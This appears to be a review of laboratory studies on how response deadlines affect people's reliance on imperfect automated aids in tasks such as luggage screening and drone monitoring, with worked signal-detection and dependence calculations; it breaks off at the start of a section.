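# Laboratory experiments on response deadlines and the use of imperfect automated aids

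## How deadline experiments with imperfect aids work

An automated aid examines something, such as an X-ray image of a bag, and recommends an answer, while a person makes the final decision. Airport screeners and radiologists work with such aids, and the aids make mistakes. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, report that modern explosives detectors for cabin baggage find 75 to 90% of bombs and raise false alarms on 6 to 20% of bags without one. Screeners usually have little time to check these alarms, and many airports give them 15 seconds per image.

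Since the 2000s, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have studied this situation in the laboratory by giving people an imperfect aid, varying the time available, and measuring whether less time makes them follow the aid more. People with no time to check the aid can do little except accept its answer. This improves the joint result if the aid is more accurate than they are, but it also means they accept the aid's errors. Findings on the effect of time pressure conflict. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies in which it made people depend on automation more and others in which it made them depend on it less. Some of this disagreement probably arises because the experiments limit time in different ways, treat late answers differently and use different measures of "following the aid".

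### One trial

In the luggage-screening experiment reported in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), each trial begins with a coloured circle that appears on the screen for half a second. Red means the aid recommends "target present" (here a gun or a knife), and green means "target absent". A fixation cross follows for a second and a half. Then the whole X-ray image appears for a fifth of a second, and a countdown starts above it, from 5 seconds for one group and from 10 for the other. The image turns grey, and the participant uses the mouse to drag a small window across it, uncovering about a sixteenth of the picture at a time. A red or green frame keeps the recommendation in view throughout. The participant presses one key for "target present" or another for "target absent", and the next trial begins.

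The sliding window is specific to this study, which used it to record how much of each bag people searched. The rest of the procedure is typical of these experiments, in which people see an image and the aid's recommendation and have a limited time to answer.

The experimenters decided in advance when the aid would be wrong. In each block of 60 bags, half of them with a target, the aid made eight false alarms and one miss, so its reliability (the share of trials on which its recommendation was correct) was 85%. They kept false alarms out of the first ten trials and put the miss near the end, so that participants could learn to trust the aid before it failed. Participants knew that the aid could err. Participants also screened bags without the aid, which showed how well they performed alone. Rosbach and colleagues instead used a working image model whose errors were unplanned. This is more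 realistic, but it gives experimenters less control over which errors participants see and when.

### Four ways of limiting time

The luggage study used a hard response deadline, with a countdown that ended the trial when it reached zero. An exposure limit instead removes the image after a set time, and people can keep thinking about what they saw. If there is no separate limit on answering, no response can be late. Hua (2023), in *The Effects of Making Independent Judgements and Time Pressure on Human Use*, asked people whether two photographs were of the same face and removed the photographs after 2, 5 or 10 seconds.

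Other experimenters only encourage participants to hurry. Hua describes earlier face-matching studies in which an on-screen bar showed participants whether they were keeping pace with a target time, but the faces stayed in view however long they took. A visible countdown that people may overrun works the same way, and its effect depends on how seriously they take it. Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists a stricter 10-second countdown, after which the interface restricted what they could do.

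The last method shortens the time allowed for a whole block of trials, for example by giving people ten minutes for a set of images. People can then spend their time on the hard images and accept the aid's answers on the rest, which a limit on each trial does not allow. Hua cites a study in which this kind of limit impaired face matching more than strict limits on single trials did. Time pressure can also apply to a larger task rather than to separate images. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, for example, changed the time requirements late in a missile-strike planning task.

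### Why less time costs accuracy

People who answer sooner have less evidence and so make more errors, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy tradeoff. On the self-terminating model of visual search, a person inspects items one at a time and stops on finding a target, so they can answer "target present" early but must check the whole bag before answering "target absent". Rieger and colleagues recorded response times that fit this model. With 10 seconds available, participants took about 3 seconds to report a target correctly and about 6.5 seconds to decide correctly that there was none. A 5-second limit therefore leaves most of the quick finds unaffected but cuts short the long searches, including some in which the participant would have found a knife in the sixth second.

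Haste also changes how people examine images. Rieger and colleagues cite an earlier luggage study in which participants told to favour speed inspected less of the image and made fewer and shorter fixations (pauses of the eye).

More time stops improving accuracy once people have enough of it. In one face-matching study that Hua describes, people performed near chance when they saw the faces for 0.2 seconds and reached almost 90% correct at 2 seconds, about the same as with no limit. The length of a deadline alone therefore doesn't show how much pressure it creates. If the "short" condition of an experiment gives people enough time to perform about as well as they would with no limit, it applies hardly any pressure, and finding no change in how they use the aid is weak evidence that pressure doesn't matter.

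### Hits, false alarms and what they measure

A trial with a yes-or-no answer can end in four ways. When there is a target, "target present" is a hit and "target absent" is a miss. When there is none, "target present" is a false alarm and "target absent" is a correct rejection. The same words describe the aid's recommendations. Over one block of 60 bags, the aid in the luggage study did this:

| Aid's recommendation | 30 bags with a target | 30 bags without |
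|---|---|---|
| "Target present" | 29 hits | 8 false alarms |
| "Target absent" | 1 miss | 22 correct rejections |

Percent correct is a poor summary of such a table because it mixes how well someone tells targets from non-targets with how ready that person is to say "target present" (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*). Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each image gives the viewer some amount of evidence for a target, and that the viewer answers "target present" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Images with targets give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary and the distributions for images with and without targets overlap, so errors occur wherever the threshold lies.

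Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The response criterion, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the neutral point midway between them. Both follow from the hit rate and the false alarm rate:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left. It gives 0 for 50% and about 1 for 84%.

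A person who catches 90% of targets and raises false alarms on 20% of harmless bags has a d' of about 2.12 and a c of about −0.22, since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.20) is −0.84. A d' of zero would mean that the person cannot tell the two kinds of bag apart, and the negative c means a lean towards "target present". Suppose the same person becomes more cautious, so that hits fall to 68% and false alarms to 5%. If half the bags hold a target, percent correct drops from 85 to 81.5, and anyone looking only at the hit rate would conclude that performance had collapsed. But d' is still about 2.11, so the person discriminates as well as before and has only moved the threshold, to a c of about 0.59.

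An aid's reliability has the same weakness as percent correct, and it also depends on how common targets are. The simulated explosives detector in the study by Huegli and colleagues was right on 91% of images even though it missed a quarter of the bombs, because only 12% of the images contained one. The formula gives it a d' of about 2.2, which is lower than the luggage aid's d' of about 2.5, although the table lists the luggage aid as only 85% reliable.

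In a small experiment, a participant may find all 30 targets, giving a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. Researchers often avoid this by adding 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of trials behind each rate, so 30 out of 30 becomes 30.5 out of 31. d' is unaffected by bias only if both distributions are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that researchers cannot test this with yes-or-no answers. Some studies therefore report d_a, a similar measure that allows for unequal widths.

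### What happens to late answers

An experimenter who sets a hard deadline must decide how to count a missing response. Rieger and colleagues told participants that failing to respond in time counted as "target absent". This rule is reasonable enough for someone who has searched and found nothing, but it produces a miss whenever a target is present and the participant runs out of time.

Suppose the person with 90% hits and 20% false alarms runs out of time on a random tenth of trials. Scoring each missing answer as a "no" turns a tenth of the hits into misses and a tenth of the false alarms into correct rejections, which leaves 81% hits and 18% false alarms. Sensitivity falls from 2.12 to about 1.79, and the criterion moves from −0.22 to about 0.02. The person appears less perceptive and more cautious, but only because some answers are missing.

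One alternative, excluding late trials, tends to remove the hardest images and so makes the hurried group's performance look better than it was. Another, counting all late trials as errors, adds false alarms that participants did not make.

Participants can also let the deadline pass on purpose. One participant in the 5-second group never pressed the "target absent" key on bags without a target and instead let the time run out, which the rules allowed as a way to answer. Researchers cannot tell from the data whether a missing response was a deliberate "no" or a search cut off by the deadline. Rieger and colleagues also excluded three people, all from the 5-second group, who had either not responded at all or not uncovered any of the image in the second half of the session.

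The scoring rule also affects how dependence on the aid is measured. If a failure to respond is scored as "target absent", it counts as agreement when the aid said "target absent" and as disagreement when the aid raised an alarm. A tighter deadline can then make people appear to accept more of the aid's all-clears and fewer of its alarms, even if their opinion of the aid hasn't changed.

### What counts as following the aid

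Agreement is the share of trials on which the person's final answer matches the aid's. Someone with 90% hits and 20% false alarms who ignored the aid in the table would still agree with it on about 76% of trials (assuming the two make their errors independently), because both are usually right. If time pressure changed those rates to 80% and 30%, agreement would fall to about 69%, even though the person was still ignoring the aid. A deadline can therefore lower agreement without changing how much people rely on the aid. If agreement stays steady under time pressure, people may be relying on the aid more.

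Researchers want to measure dependence, the extent to which the aid's advice, rather than the person's own inspection, determines the answer. They can't tell this from a single answer, so they estimate it by comparing aided answers either with answers from unaided trials under the same time limit or with the answers people gave before seeing the advice. Occasionally dependence can be observed almost directly, as when one participant in the luggage task never uncovered any part of the target-free bags while the aid was on.

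Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, follows Meyer in dividing dependence into compliance, which is acting on an aid's alarm, and reliance, which is holding back when the aid indicates that all is well. Huegli and colleagues measure compliance as the proportion of "target present" answers on trials with an alarm, whether the alarm is true or false. Separating the two is useful because alarms and all-clears can differ greatly in accuracy. In the table, 29 of 37 alarms (78%) are correct, compared with 22 of 23 all-clears (96%). It therefore makes sense to check alarms more carefully than all-clears, and a single figure for agreement would hide that difference. Terms vary between studies, and Hua uses "reliance" for any change of answer towards the aid's.

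Overreliance means giving the aid's answer when the aid is wrong. Counting every such trial includes errors that the person would have made anyway. Rosbach and colleagues count only the cases where a pathologist had been right without the aid and switched to a wrong answer after wrong advice. Both counts tend to be small, because a good aid is seldom wrong. Each participant in the luggage study saw two blocks with the aid, and so had exactly two chances to miss a target by following it. Hua's participants received six wrong recommendations in 78 trials, spread over three exposure times. With so few wrong recommendations, an experiment can easily fail to detect a real effect of time pressure on overreliance.

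A person can rely too much on an aid on particular trials and still have a good overall policy. Someone who accepts every recommendation from an aid that is right 95% of the time will be wrong on the other 5%, but may still do better than they would by checking. This is the reason for the aid-alone benchmark, which is the performance that would result from accepting every recommendation. To judge whether the aid helps, researchers instead compare the person and aid together with the unaided person. A common finding in the field is that the pair does better than the person alone but worse than the aid alone. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, an early experiment with deadlines found that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and performed worse than it did, while hurried people followed it and matched or exceeded its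 performance. The pair can in principle outperform both the person and the aid, since the person may catch targets that the aid misses.

### Advice before or after the person's own look

In an advice-first design, such as the luggage study, the recommendation comes before the inspection or together with it. This is close to how a screener works, with the alarm already on the screen, and it lets the experimenter see how the advice affects where people look, how much they look at and when they stop. The design cannot show how the person would have answered for the same image without the aid, so the experimenter has to infer that from other trials.

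In an advice-second design, participants answer once before seeing the aid's advice and once after. Hua's participants judged pairs of faces this way, so the data showed every change of mind, its direction and whether it was for the better. When answers are numbers, researchers can also compute the weight of advice, which is the shift from first to final estimate divided by the distance from first estimate to advice. A pathologist who estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees the aid's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

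Asking for an answer before showing the advice makes the task somewhat artificial. Advice that arrives after the inspection can't guide or shorten the search, and people who have already given an answer may defend it. Hua expected people to do this but did not find it. Final accuracy was similar with and without a first answer, although the group that gave no first answer came from an earlier study. Rosbach and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting unaided estimates two weeks before the aided ones. However, people rarely give the same estimate twice, so some of the change between sessions would have occurred without advice.

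The effect of a deadline also depends on whether the advice comes before or after the person's own judgement. When the advice comes first, a deadline leaves less time to check it. When it comes second, the deadline weakens the person's independent judgement, but they still have time to weigh that judgement against the advice if the final answer has no limit. A deadline that increases dependence on the aid in one arrangement may therefore not increase it in the other.

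## Imperfect aids before researchers varied the time allowed, 2000 to 2008

The deadline experiments grew out of the puzzling finding that people with a good aid often did worse than the aid would have done alone. *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) summarises one such study, by Wiegmann (2002), in which the aid was right 80% of the time. Participants who agreed with the aid most of the time were also right about 80% of the time, and those who agreed less often did worse.

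In Wiegmann's task people could not see the raw data behind the aid's answer, so they had no grounds for overruling it. Someone who follows an 80% accurate aid on a random 80% of trials and contradicts it on the rest will be right on 68% of all trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). People who can inspect the evidence have better reasons to disagree, but Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, note that they often do worse than if they had left every decision to either themselves or the aid, whichever was more accurate.

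### Why people overrule a good aid

One explanation is that people expect too much of an aid at first. According to the research Swanson reviews, they tend to assume that an aid will outperform them, even when they know it is imperfect, and they lose trust when they see it fail. People who believe they have spotted a target the aid missed may stop using it, although the experimenter has told them it is more accurate than they are. Without feedback, they have no similar record of their own mistakes. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that people trusted an aid more once they knew why it made errors, but this also led them to rely on a less reliable aid as much as on a better one.

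Underuse of aids was common, but researchers also found overuse. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared people who had worked with a perfect aid with people who had seen it fail. The first group relied on it completely and looked at no other information, while the second group trusted it less.

Signal detection theory makes it possible to calculate how much people should lean on an aid. In Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model (1985), which Bartlett and McCarley describe, the aid answers first and the person then chooses a threshold for answering "target present". The threshold should be low after an alarm and high after an all-clear. If false alarms and misses are equally costly, the best setting is

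β = (1 − p) / p

Here p is the probability of a target given the aid's recommendation, and β is how many times more likely the person's own evidence must be with a target than without one to justify answering "target present". For the luggage aid described earlier, 29 of 37 alarms were true, so β after an alarm is 8/29, or about 0.28. A screener should answer "target present" unless the image favours a harmless bag by more than about 3.6 to 1. After an all-clear, only one bag in 23 holds a target, so β is 22 and the screener should overrule the aid only if the image favours a target by more than 22 to 1.

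People move their thresholds in these directions, but by less than the formula recommends. As a result, they reject some correct alarms and see targets in some bags that the aid has correctly cleared. Bartlett and McCarley caution that almost any strategy of tending to agree with the aid would produce similar shifts, so the data don't establish that people adjust a threshold.

The puzzle has persisted since the 2000s. In Bartlett and McCarley's own experiments, people used a 93% reliable aid to help them judge whether blue or orange dots dominated an image. Their sensitivity came closest to the predictions of the two least efficient of seven strategies for combining their own judgement with the aid's. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), a study of 127 participants, reports that people use aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

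### False-alarm-prone and miss-prone aids

Much of the early work concerned alarms for people doing several tasks at once. Dixon and Wickens (2006) had pilots fly a simulated drone through a series of waypoints and search for targets on the ground while watching four gauges for system failures. An aid sounded an alert when it detected a failure. The researchers varied how reliable the alert was and whether it erred towards false alarms or misses, but not how long the pilots had to respond.

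*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes two aids that were each 64% reliable. One caught 94% of failures, but a third of its alarms were false. The other caught 67% of failures, but only 6% of its alarms were false. Participants performed 0.42 to 0.78 standard deviations worse with these aids than with no aid, although only two of the four differences were statistically significant. With an 80% reliable aid, the differences were smaller and not significant.

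Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, repeated part of this experiment with an eye tracker and 39 student pilots in four groups. Each pilot faced ten system failures. Each failure lasted 30 seconds in every group, after which an alarm signalled that the pilot had missed it. "Busy" in the table means the failure occurred while the pilot was inspecting a ground target.

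| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | 60% reliable, false-alarm-prone | 60% reliable, miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Looking time spent on gauges when not busy | 13% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Ground targets found when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Pilots with the miss-prone aid couldn't assume that all was well when it was silent. They watched the gauges even more than pilots with no aid, and seemed to find fewer ground targets, though that trend was only marginally significant. When the alert did sound, they looked at the gauges within about 4 seconds, as quickly as pilots with a perfect aid. Busy pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look, and then seem to have spent about 7 more seconds checking whether the alarm was true.

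The same aids did no such harm when pilots were not busy. In those periods all four groups detected every failure, and pilots with an aid responded in 2 to 3.4 seconds, compared with 7.2 seconds without one. Each pilot faced only ten failures, split between busy and quiet periods, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, used a simpler task and an aid that made many more errors. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge's value left a safe range, which happened on half of the trials. Each trial lasted 30 seconds, and these failures began 5 to 12 seconds in, so participants had at least 18 seconds to respond.

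Over 80 trials, the false-alarm-prone aid caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms. The miss-prone aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both aids were therefore correct on 60% of trials, and participants knew which kind of error to expect. They could have responded immediately to the miss-prone aid's alarms and ignored the gauge whenever the false-alarm-prone aid was silent, because the aids were always correct in those cases.

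Participants with the miss-prone aid came close to this. They responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds on average and caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms and still accepted 35% of the false ones. They also did worse on the joystick task than people with a perfect aid, even in trials with no failure and no alarm. False alarms thus seemed to reduce both compliance with alarms and reliance on all-clears, while misses reduced only reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may damage trust in the whole aid because people notice them immediately, whereas a miss can go unnoticed until the trial ends.

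The sensitivity scores show a problem other than underuse. Students without an aid had a d' of 3.03. Either imperfect aid alone would have scored about 1.4, so a student could have ignored it and done as well as students without one. Yet d' fell to 2.04 with the false-alarm-prone aid and to 2.61 with the miss-prone one, though the second drop was not significant.

When Rein and colleagues compared results across studies, aids with more false alarms tended to help less. Four data points produced this trend, and it reversed without them, so it would be too strong to conclude that false alarms are always worse than misses. The finding that people treat alarms and all-clears differently has held up better. In a meta-analysis, Schuler found that people more often accepted alarms without checking when more of the alarms were true, and more often accepted all-clears when more of those were true.

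### The 70% threshold

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an aid must be to be better than none. According to Rein and colleagues, Wickens and Dixon collected 16 studies in which people could see all the raw information, knew or had learned that the aid could err, and also worked without it. These studies yielded 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. They scored a few comparisons 2 or −2 because performance at one level of reliability was significantly better or worse than at another level that already differed from no aid. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.77. Below that level, an aid was more likely to harm performance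 than to improve it.

These scores ignore the size of an effect and depend on how many people took part, since a large study can make a trivial difference significant. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with effect sizes, meaning the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. They also dropped studies without a suitable comparison. One of these was Maltz and Shinar's 2003 study of cued target acquisition, which had compared unaided performance only with the average for aids of several reliabilities. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies they obtained

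effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which is zero at a reliability of 0.65. This is close to the original figure, but the confidence interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72.

The threshold also depends on only nine negative effects, all from two studies by the same research group, both of which used simulated aircraft and several simultaneous tasks. Without those two studies, there would be no crossing point to estimate. One visual search study in the same set found a large benefit from an aid that was only 67% reliable. Reliability is also an awkward scale for such a threshold because it depends on how common targets are. One aid in the analysis was 95% reliable but found only 40% of targets.

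Other studies support a threshold of some kind. Swanson cites Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), who studied a simulated command task, for the claim that an aid loses its value below a certain level of reliability. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids with 85% and 96% reliability improved discrimination while a 60% reliable aid did not. Those results fit a threshold of 80% as well as one of 70%, so it seems safest to treat 70% as a rough average for the tasks studied. How well people perform unaided must matter too, since an aid that is right 75% of the time offers little to someone who is right 95% of the time.

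### Why a fixed time limit cannot show the effect of a deadline

Both the eye-tracking study and the joystick study limited response time, but neither varied the limit. The limit hardly mattered in the joystick task, because people had at least 18 seconds to respond and average response times were below 2 seconds. People had enough time to check alarms and often did so.

The 30-second limit in the drone study was probably tighter for busy pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid, who took 23 seconds on average to respond. They might have reported some of the failures they missed if they had had a few more seconds. A 15-second limit might have raised their detection rate by making them accept alarms without checking, or it might equally have lowered it by making them ignore more alarms. The experiment can't show which would have happened because every group had the same limit. Comparing it with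 the joystick study doesn't help, because the tasks, the participants and the aids' errors all differed.

Comparing busy and quiet periods also can't show how a deadline affects the use of an aid. A busy pilot can leave an alarm unanswered and carry on with the camera, but someone with 2 seconds to classify a single image has no other task to turn to, and accepting the aid's answer is the quickest way to respond. Evidence that workload makes people use automation more was also mixed. Swanson cites a 1993 study in which participants could hand a tracking task over to automation but did so no more often when they were busy.

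To test the effect of a deadline, researchers must give people the same task and aid under at least two time limits, and measure unaided performance under each. Rice and colleagues ran such experiments from 2008. They proposed that a short deadline would stop people from underusing the aid by leaving them no time to second-guess it.

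## The first deadline experiments, 2008 to 2009

Stephen Rice and colleagues began with a simulated drone mission in which people searched for targets with an imperfect aid. Rice, Hughes, McCarley and Keller presented *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), a four-page paper, at the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in New York. In 2009 the group reported both effects named in the title. People with less time depended on the aid more, and they sometimes did better as a result.

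Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) describe the design most clearly in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*. They varied the reliability of the aid and the time people had to evaluate its recommendations. Participants under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid. This extra dependence improved the joint result when the aid was highly reliable, but with an unreliable aid the joint result was worse under time pressure. The abstract gives no number of participants, time limits, reliability levels, agreement rates or accuracy figures, so the size of the effects is unclear.

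A second paper from 2009 was by Rice and Keller alone, and this report relies on later summaries of it by the same group. According to *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2010), people under time pressure tended to comply more with a diagnostic aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises the same experiment and reports that only the hurried people performed as well as or better than their highly reliable aid.

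The time limits were probably severe. Rieger and colleagues describe the time pressure in this research as extreme, and much stronger than in their own luggage study, which had a 5-second limit. They suggest that the pressure may have forced participants to depend on the aid.

Summaries of these experiments differ on how time pressure "helps". The stronger claim is that people using an aid do better when hurried than when unhurried with the same aid, while the weaker claim is that the aid only reduces the harm done by hurrying. Rieger and colleagues make the weaker claim, writing that a highly reliable aid could ameliorate the effects of time pressure. Rice and Keller's comparison with the aid's own performance supports the stronger claim.

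### Why the effect depends on the aid's reliability

A simple model shows how one change in behaviour can help with one aid and hurt with another. Imagine someone who accepts the aid's answer outright on a share *a* of trials and judges the rest alone, with accuracy *p*. The aid is right with probability *r*, and its errors are independent of the person's. The accuracy of the pair is then

accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *p*

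The numbers in this example are invented. Without a deadline, a person is right on 85% of images when judging alone and accepts the aid's answer outright on 30% of trials. A deadline cuts the person's own accuracy to 65%. The person may then keep accepting 30% of the aid's answers outright or increase that share to 80%.

| Invented person | Own accuracy (*p*) | Share accepted outright (*a*) | Joint accuracy with a 95% reliable aid | Joint accuracy with a 60% reliable aid |
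|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 85% | 30% | 88% | 77.5% |
| Hurried, no more dependent | 65% | 30% | 74% | 63.5% |
| Hurried, more dependent | 65% | 80% | 89% | 61% |

With the 95% reliable aid, the deadline would lower the pair's score by 14 percentage points if the person's habits stayed the same. Greater dependence on the aid makes up for that loss and adds one more point. With the 60% reliable aid, greater dependence makes a bad result slightly worse.

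To separate the two effects, write *a*₁ and *p*₁ for the unhurried person and *a*₂ and *p*₂ for the hurried one:

change in accuracy = (*a*₂ − *a*₁) × (*r* − *p*₂) − (1 − *a*₁) × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

The first term is what the person gains or loses by following the aid more, and the second is what the person loses by judging in a hurry. The person gains 15 points by following the better aid more, but loses 2.5 points by following the worse aid more. Judging in a hurry loses the person 14 points with either aid.

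So most of the harm with the unreliable aid in this example has nothing to do with dependence. People under time pressure see less of each image, so their joint accuracy would be expected to fall even if they ignored the aid completely. If time pressure makes people less accurate on their own, then in the model joint accuracy can rise only if they also depend more on the aid. In the 2009 results, the improvement with the highly reliable aid is therefore much better evidence of increased dependence than the deterioration with the unreliable one.

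The improvement also depends on narrow conditions. With the 95% reliable aid, the hurried person has to accept about 77% of recommendations outright just to match the unhurried score of 88%. Someone whose acceptance rate rose only from 30% to 60% would score 83%, which is better than 74% but still below the unhurried score. Even if the rate rises to 80%, the deadline improves the joint result only when the aid is more than 93% reliable. An experimenter who used a good but not excellent aid could easily find that people relied on it more under the deadline and that the joint score still fell.

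When the deadline does harm, depending more on the aid can be the right response, because it raises accuracy whenever *r* is greater than *p*, that is, whenever the aid is more accurate than the person under the same time limit. For example, if the aid is right 75% of the time, a person who is right 85% of the time without a deadline would do best to ignore it, but should follow it if the deadline lowers their own accuracy to 65%. If the hurried person follows the aid on 80% of trials, the pair scores 73%, compared with 68% at the old level of dependence and 82% without the deadline. Someone who compared only the 82% with the 73% might blame the extra dependence for the loss, when it had made the loss smaller.

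### What happens to the aid's errors

Joint accuracy hides a change in the kinds of errors people make. In a task with two possible answers, someone who judges wrongly when the aid is also wrong gives the same answer as the aid. The share of the aid's errors that end up as the final answer is therefore

acceptance of the aid's errors = *a* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

For the unhurried person this is 40.5%. For the hurried person it is 54.5% if dependence stays the same and 87% if dependence rises. Over 4,000 images, an aid that is 95% reliable would make 200 errors and 3,800 correct recommendations, with these results:

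| Invented person | Aid's errors accepted, out of 200 | Correct advice rejected, out of 3,800 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 81 | 399 | 480 |
| Hurried, no more dependent | 109 | 931 | 1,040 |
| Hurried, more dependent | 174 | 266 | 440 |

The hurried person, who depends more on the aid, makes 40 fewer errors in total than the unhurried person by rejecting correct advice less often. But the hurried person also misses 174 of the aid's 200 errors, while the unhurried person misses 81.

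Whether the deadline is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is. It adds 93 accepted errors and removes 133 mistaken rejections, so it does more harm than good if an accepted error is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a mistaken rejection. A screening service might well put the ratio higher than that if most of the aid's errors were missed weapons, but might put it lower if most were false alarms that a colleague could clear in a minute.

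The person in the middle row of the table is no more dependent on the aid than before, but now gives its wrong answer on 54.5% of the trials where it errs, up from 40.5%. The extra cases are the person's own mistakes, which in a two-choice task match the aid's. More agreement with wrong advice in such a task therefore does not by itself prove more dependence.

Agreement over all trials is misleading in the opposite direction, because hurry alone lowers it. With the 95% reliable aid, it falls from 87% for the unhurried person to 74% for the hurried one. If dependence also rises to 80%, overall agreement reaches 93%. A rise in overall agreement under a deadline is therefore fairly strong evidence that people are depending on the aid more, while a rise in agreement with its errors is weak evidence. Rice and colleagues reported greater dependence, but it is unclear from the abstracts which measure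 they used.

Researchers can combine the two kinds of trial to cancel out the person's own accuracy. When the aid is right, the model gives an agreement rate of *a* + (1 − *a*) × *p*. Adding the rate for trials on which it is wrong gives 1 + *a*, so

*a* = agreement when the aid is right + agreement when it is wrong − 1

The unhurried person agrees with 89.5% of the correct recommendations and 40.5% of the wrong ones, which gives 30%. The hurried person who has not changed agrees with 75.5% and 54.5%, which also gives 30%. But the calculation fails if the images the aid gets wrong are also harder for people, as they often will be with a real detector. It is also imprecise when the aid is highly reliable, because there are few wrong recommendations.

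### Why the experiments need an unaided baseline

A sounder approach is to measure how people perform without the aid under each time limit. Suppose a hurried group with a 95% reliable aid scores 89%. They might be people who would score only 65% alone and who accept 80% of recommendations outright. They might equally be people who would score 85% alone and accept 40% outright, in which case the deadline has put them under hardly any pressure. A block of unaided trials with the same deadline would show which explanation is right.

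Once the unaided accuracy is known, the model can be solved for dependence:

*a* = (joint accuracy − *p*) / (*r* − *p*)

For the hurried person who scores 89%, this is 0.24 / 0.30, or 80%. For the unhurried person who scores 88%, it is 0.03 / 0.10, or 30%.

The formula works badly when the person and the aid are about equally accurate. A hurried person at 65% with a 60% reliable aid will score between 60% and 65% whatever the level of dependence, so an error of two percentage points in measuring the joint score would shift the estimate of *a* by 40 points. Researchers may therefore learn very little from accuracy about how far people followed an unreliable aid, and have to look at the answers themselves.

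The abstract of the 2009 drone study lists two manipulated factors, reliability and time pressure, and mentions no unaided condition. Later researchers measured unaided performance as a baseline. Rieger and colleagues included unaided blocks and found that time pressure reduced sensitivity by similar amounts with and without the aid, so they could report no sign of increased dependence. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, obtained a baseline for every image by asking participants to answer before showing them the aid's answer.

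### How a person and an aid can outperform the aid

In the simple model, the pair's accuracy is a weighted average of the person's and the aid's, so it cannot exceed the better of the two. If Rice and Keller's hurried participants were more accurate than their aid by more than chance variation, they must have chosen when to overrule it rather than accepting its advice on a random share of trials.

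Suppose a hurried person sees the target situation clearly on a quarter of the images, judges those with 98% accuracy, and accepts the answer of a 95% reliable aid on the rest. Together they score 95.75%. They do better than the aid alone only because the person is more accurate than the aid on the images the person judges. If the person's accuracy on those images were 90%, the pair would do worse than the aid alone.

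That is a demanding standard, and people may find it hard to tell when they meet it. If the unhurried person from the example, who is right 85% of the time, judges every image alone and then compares answers with the 95% reliable aid, the two will disagree on 18.5% of images. The person will be right in only 23% of those disagreements, and the hurried person would be right in 9% of theirs. With a 60% reliable aid, the unhurried person would be right in 79% of disagreements and the hurried person in 55%. Someone who is usually right can therefore be wrong in most disagreements with a very good aid, which may partly explain why people underuse good aids.

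The contingent criterion model described earlier is more realistic, because it describes people who weigh their own evidence on every image instead of copying the aid or ignoring it. Suppose that half the images contain a target, that false alarms and misses are equally bad, and that the aid is 95% reliable on both kinds of image. Someone who is right 85% of the time without the aid has a d' of about 2.07, and someone who is right 65% of the time has one of about 0.77. If both set their thresholds perfectly, they would get the following results.

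| Ideal user of a 95% reliable aid | Accuracy alone | Aid's errors accepted | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 85% | 65% | 96.1% |
| Hurried | 65% | Over 99.9% | 95.0% |

Both people follow the same rule, but the hurried one has weaker evidence, which almost never outweighs the aid's recommendation. The hurried person therefore depends more on the aid without any change of attitude towards it, and even their best strategy involves accepting nearly all of its errors.

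A deadline does not help an ideal user, though, because someone who weighs the evidence correctly can always use more time to catch some of the aid's errors. A deadline can raise joint accuracy only if people with more time use the aid badly. If the gains that Rice and colleagues report are real, the participants with more time must have been rejecting a great deal of correct advice.

### Why hurried people might follow the aid more

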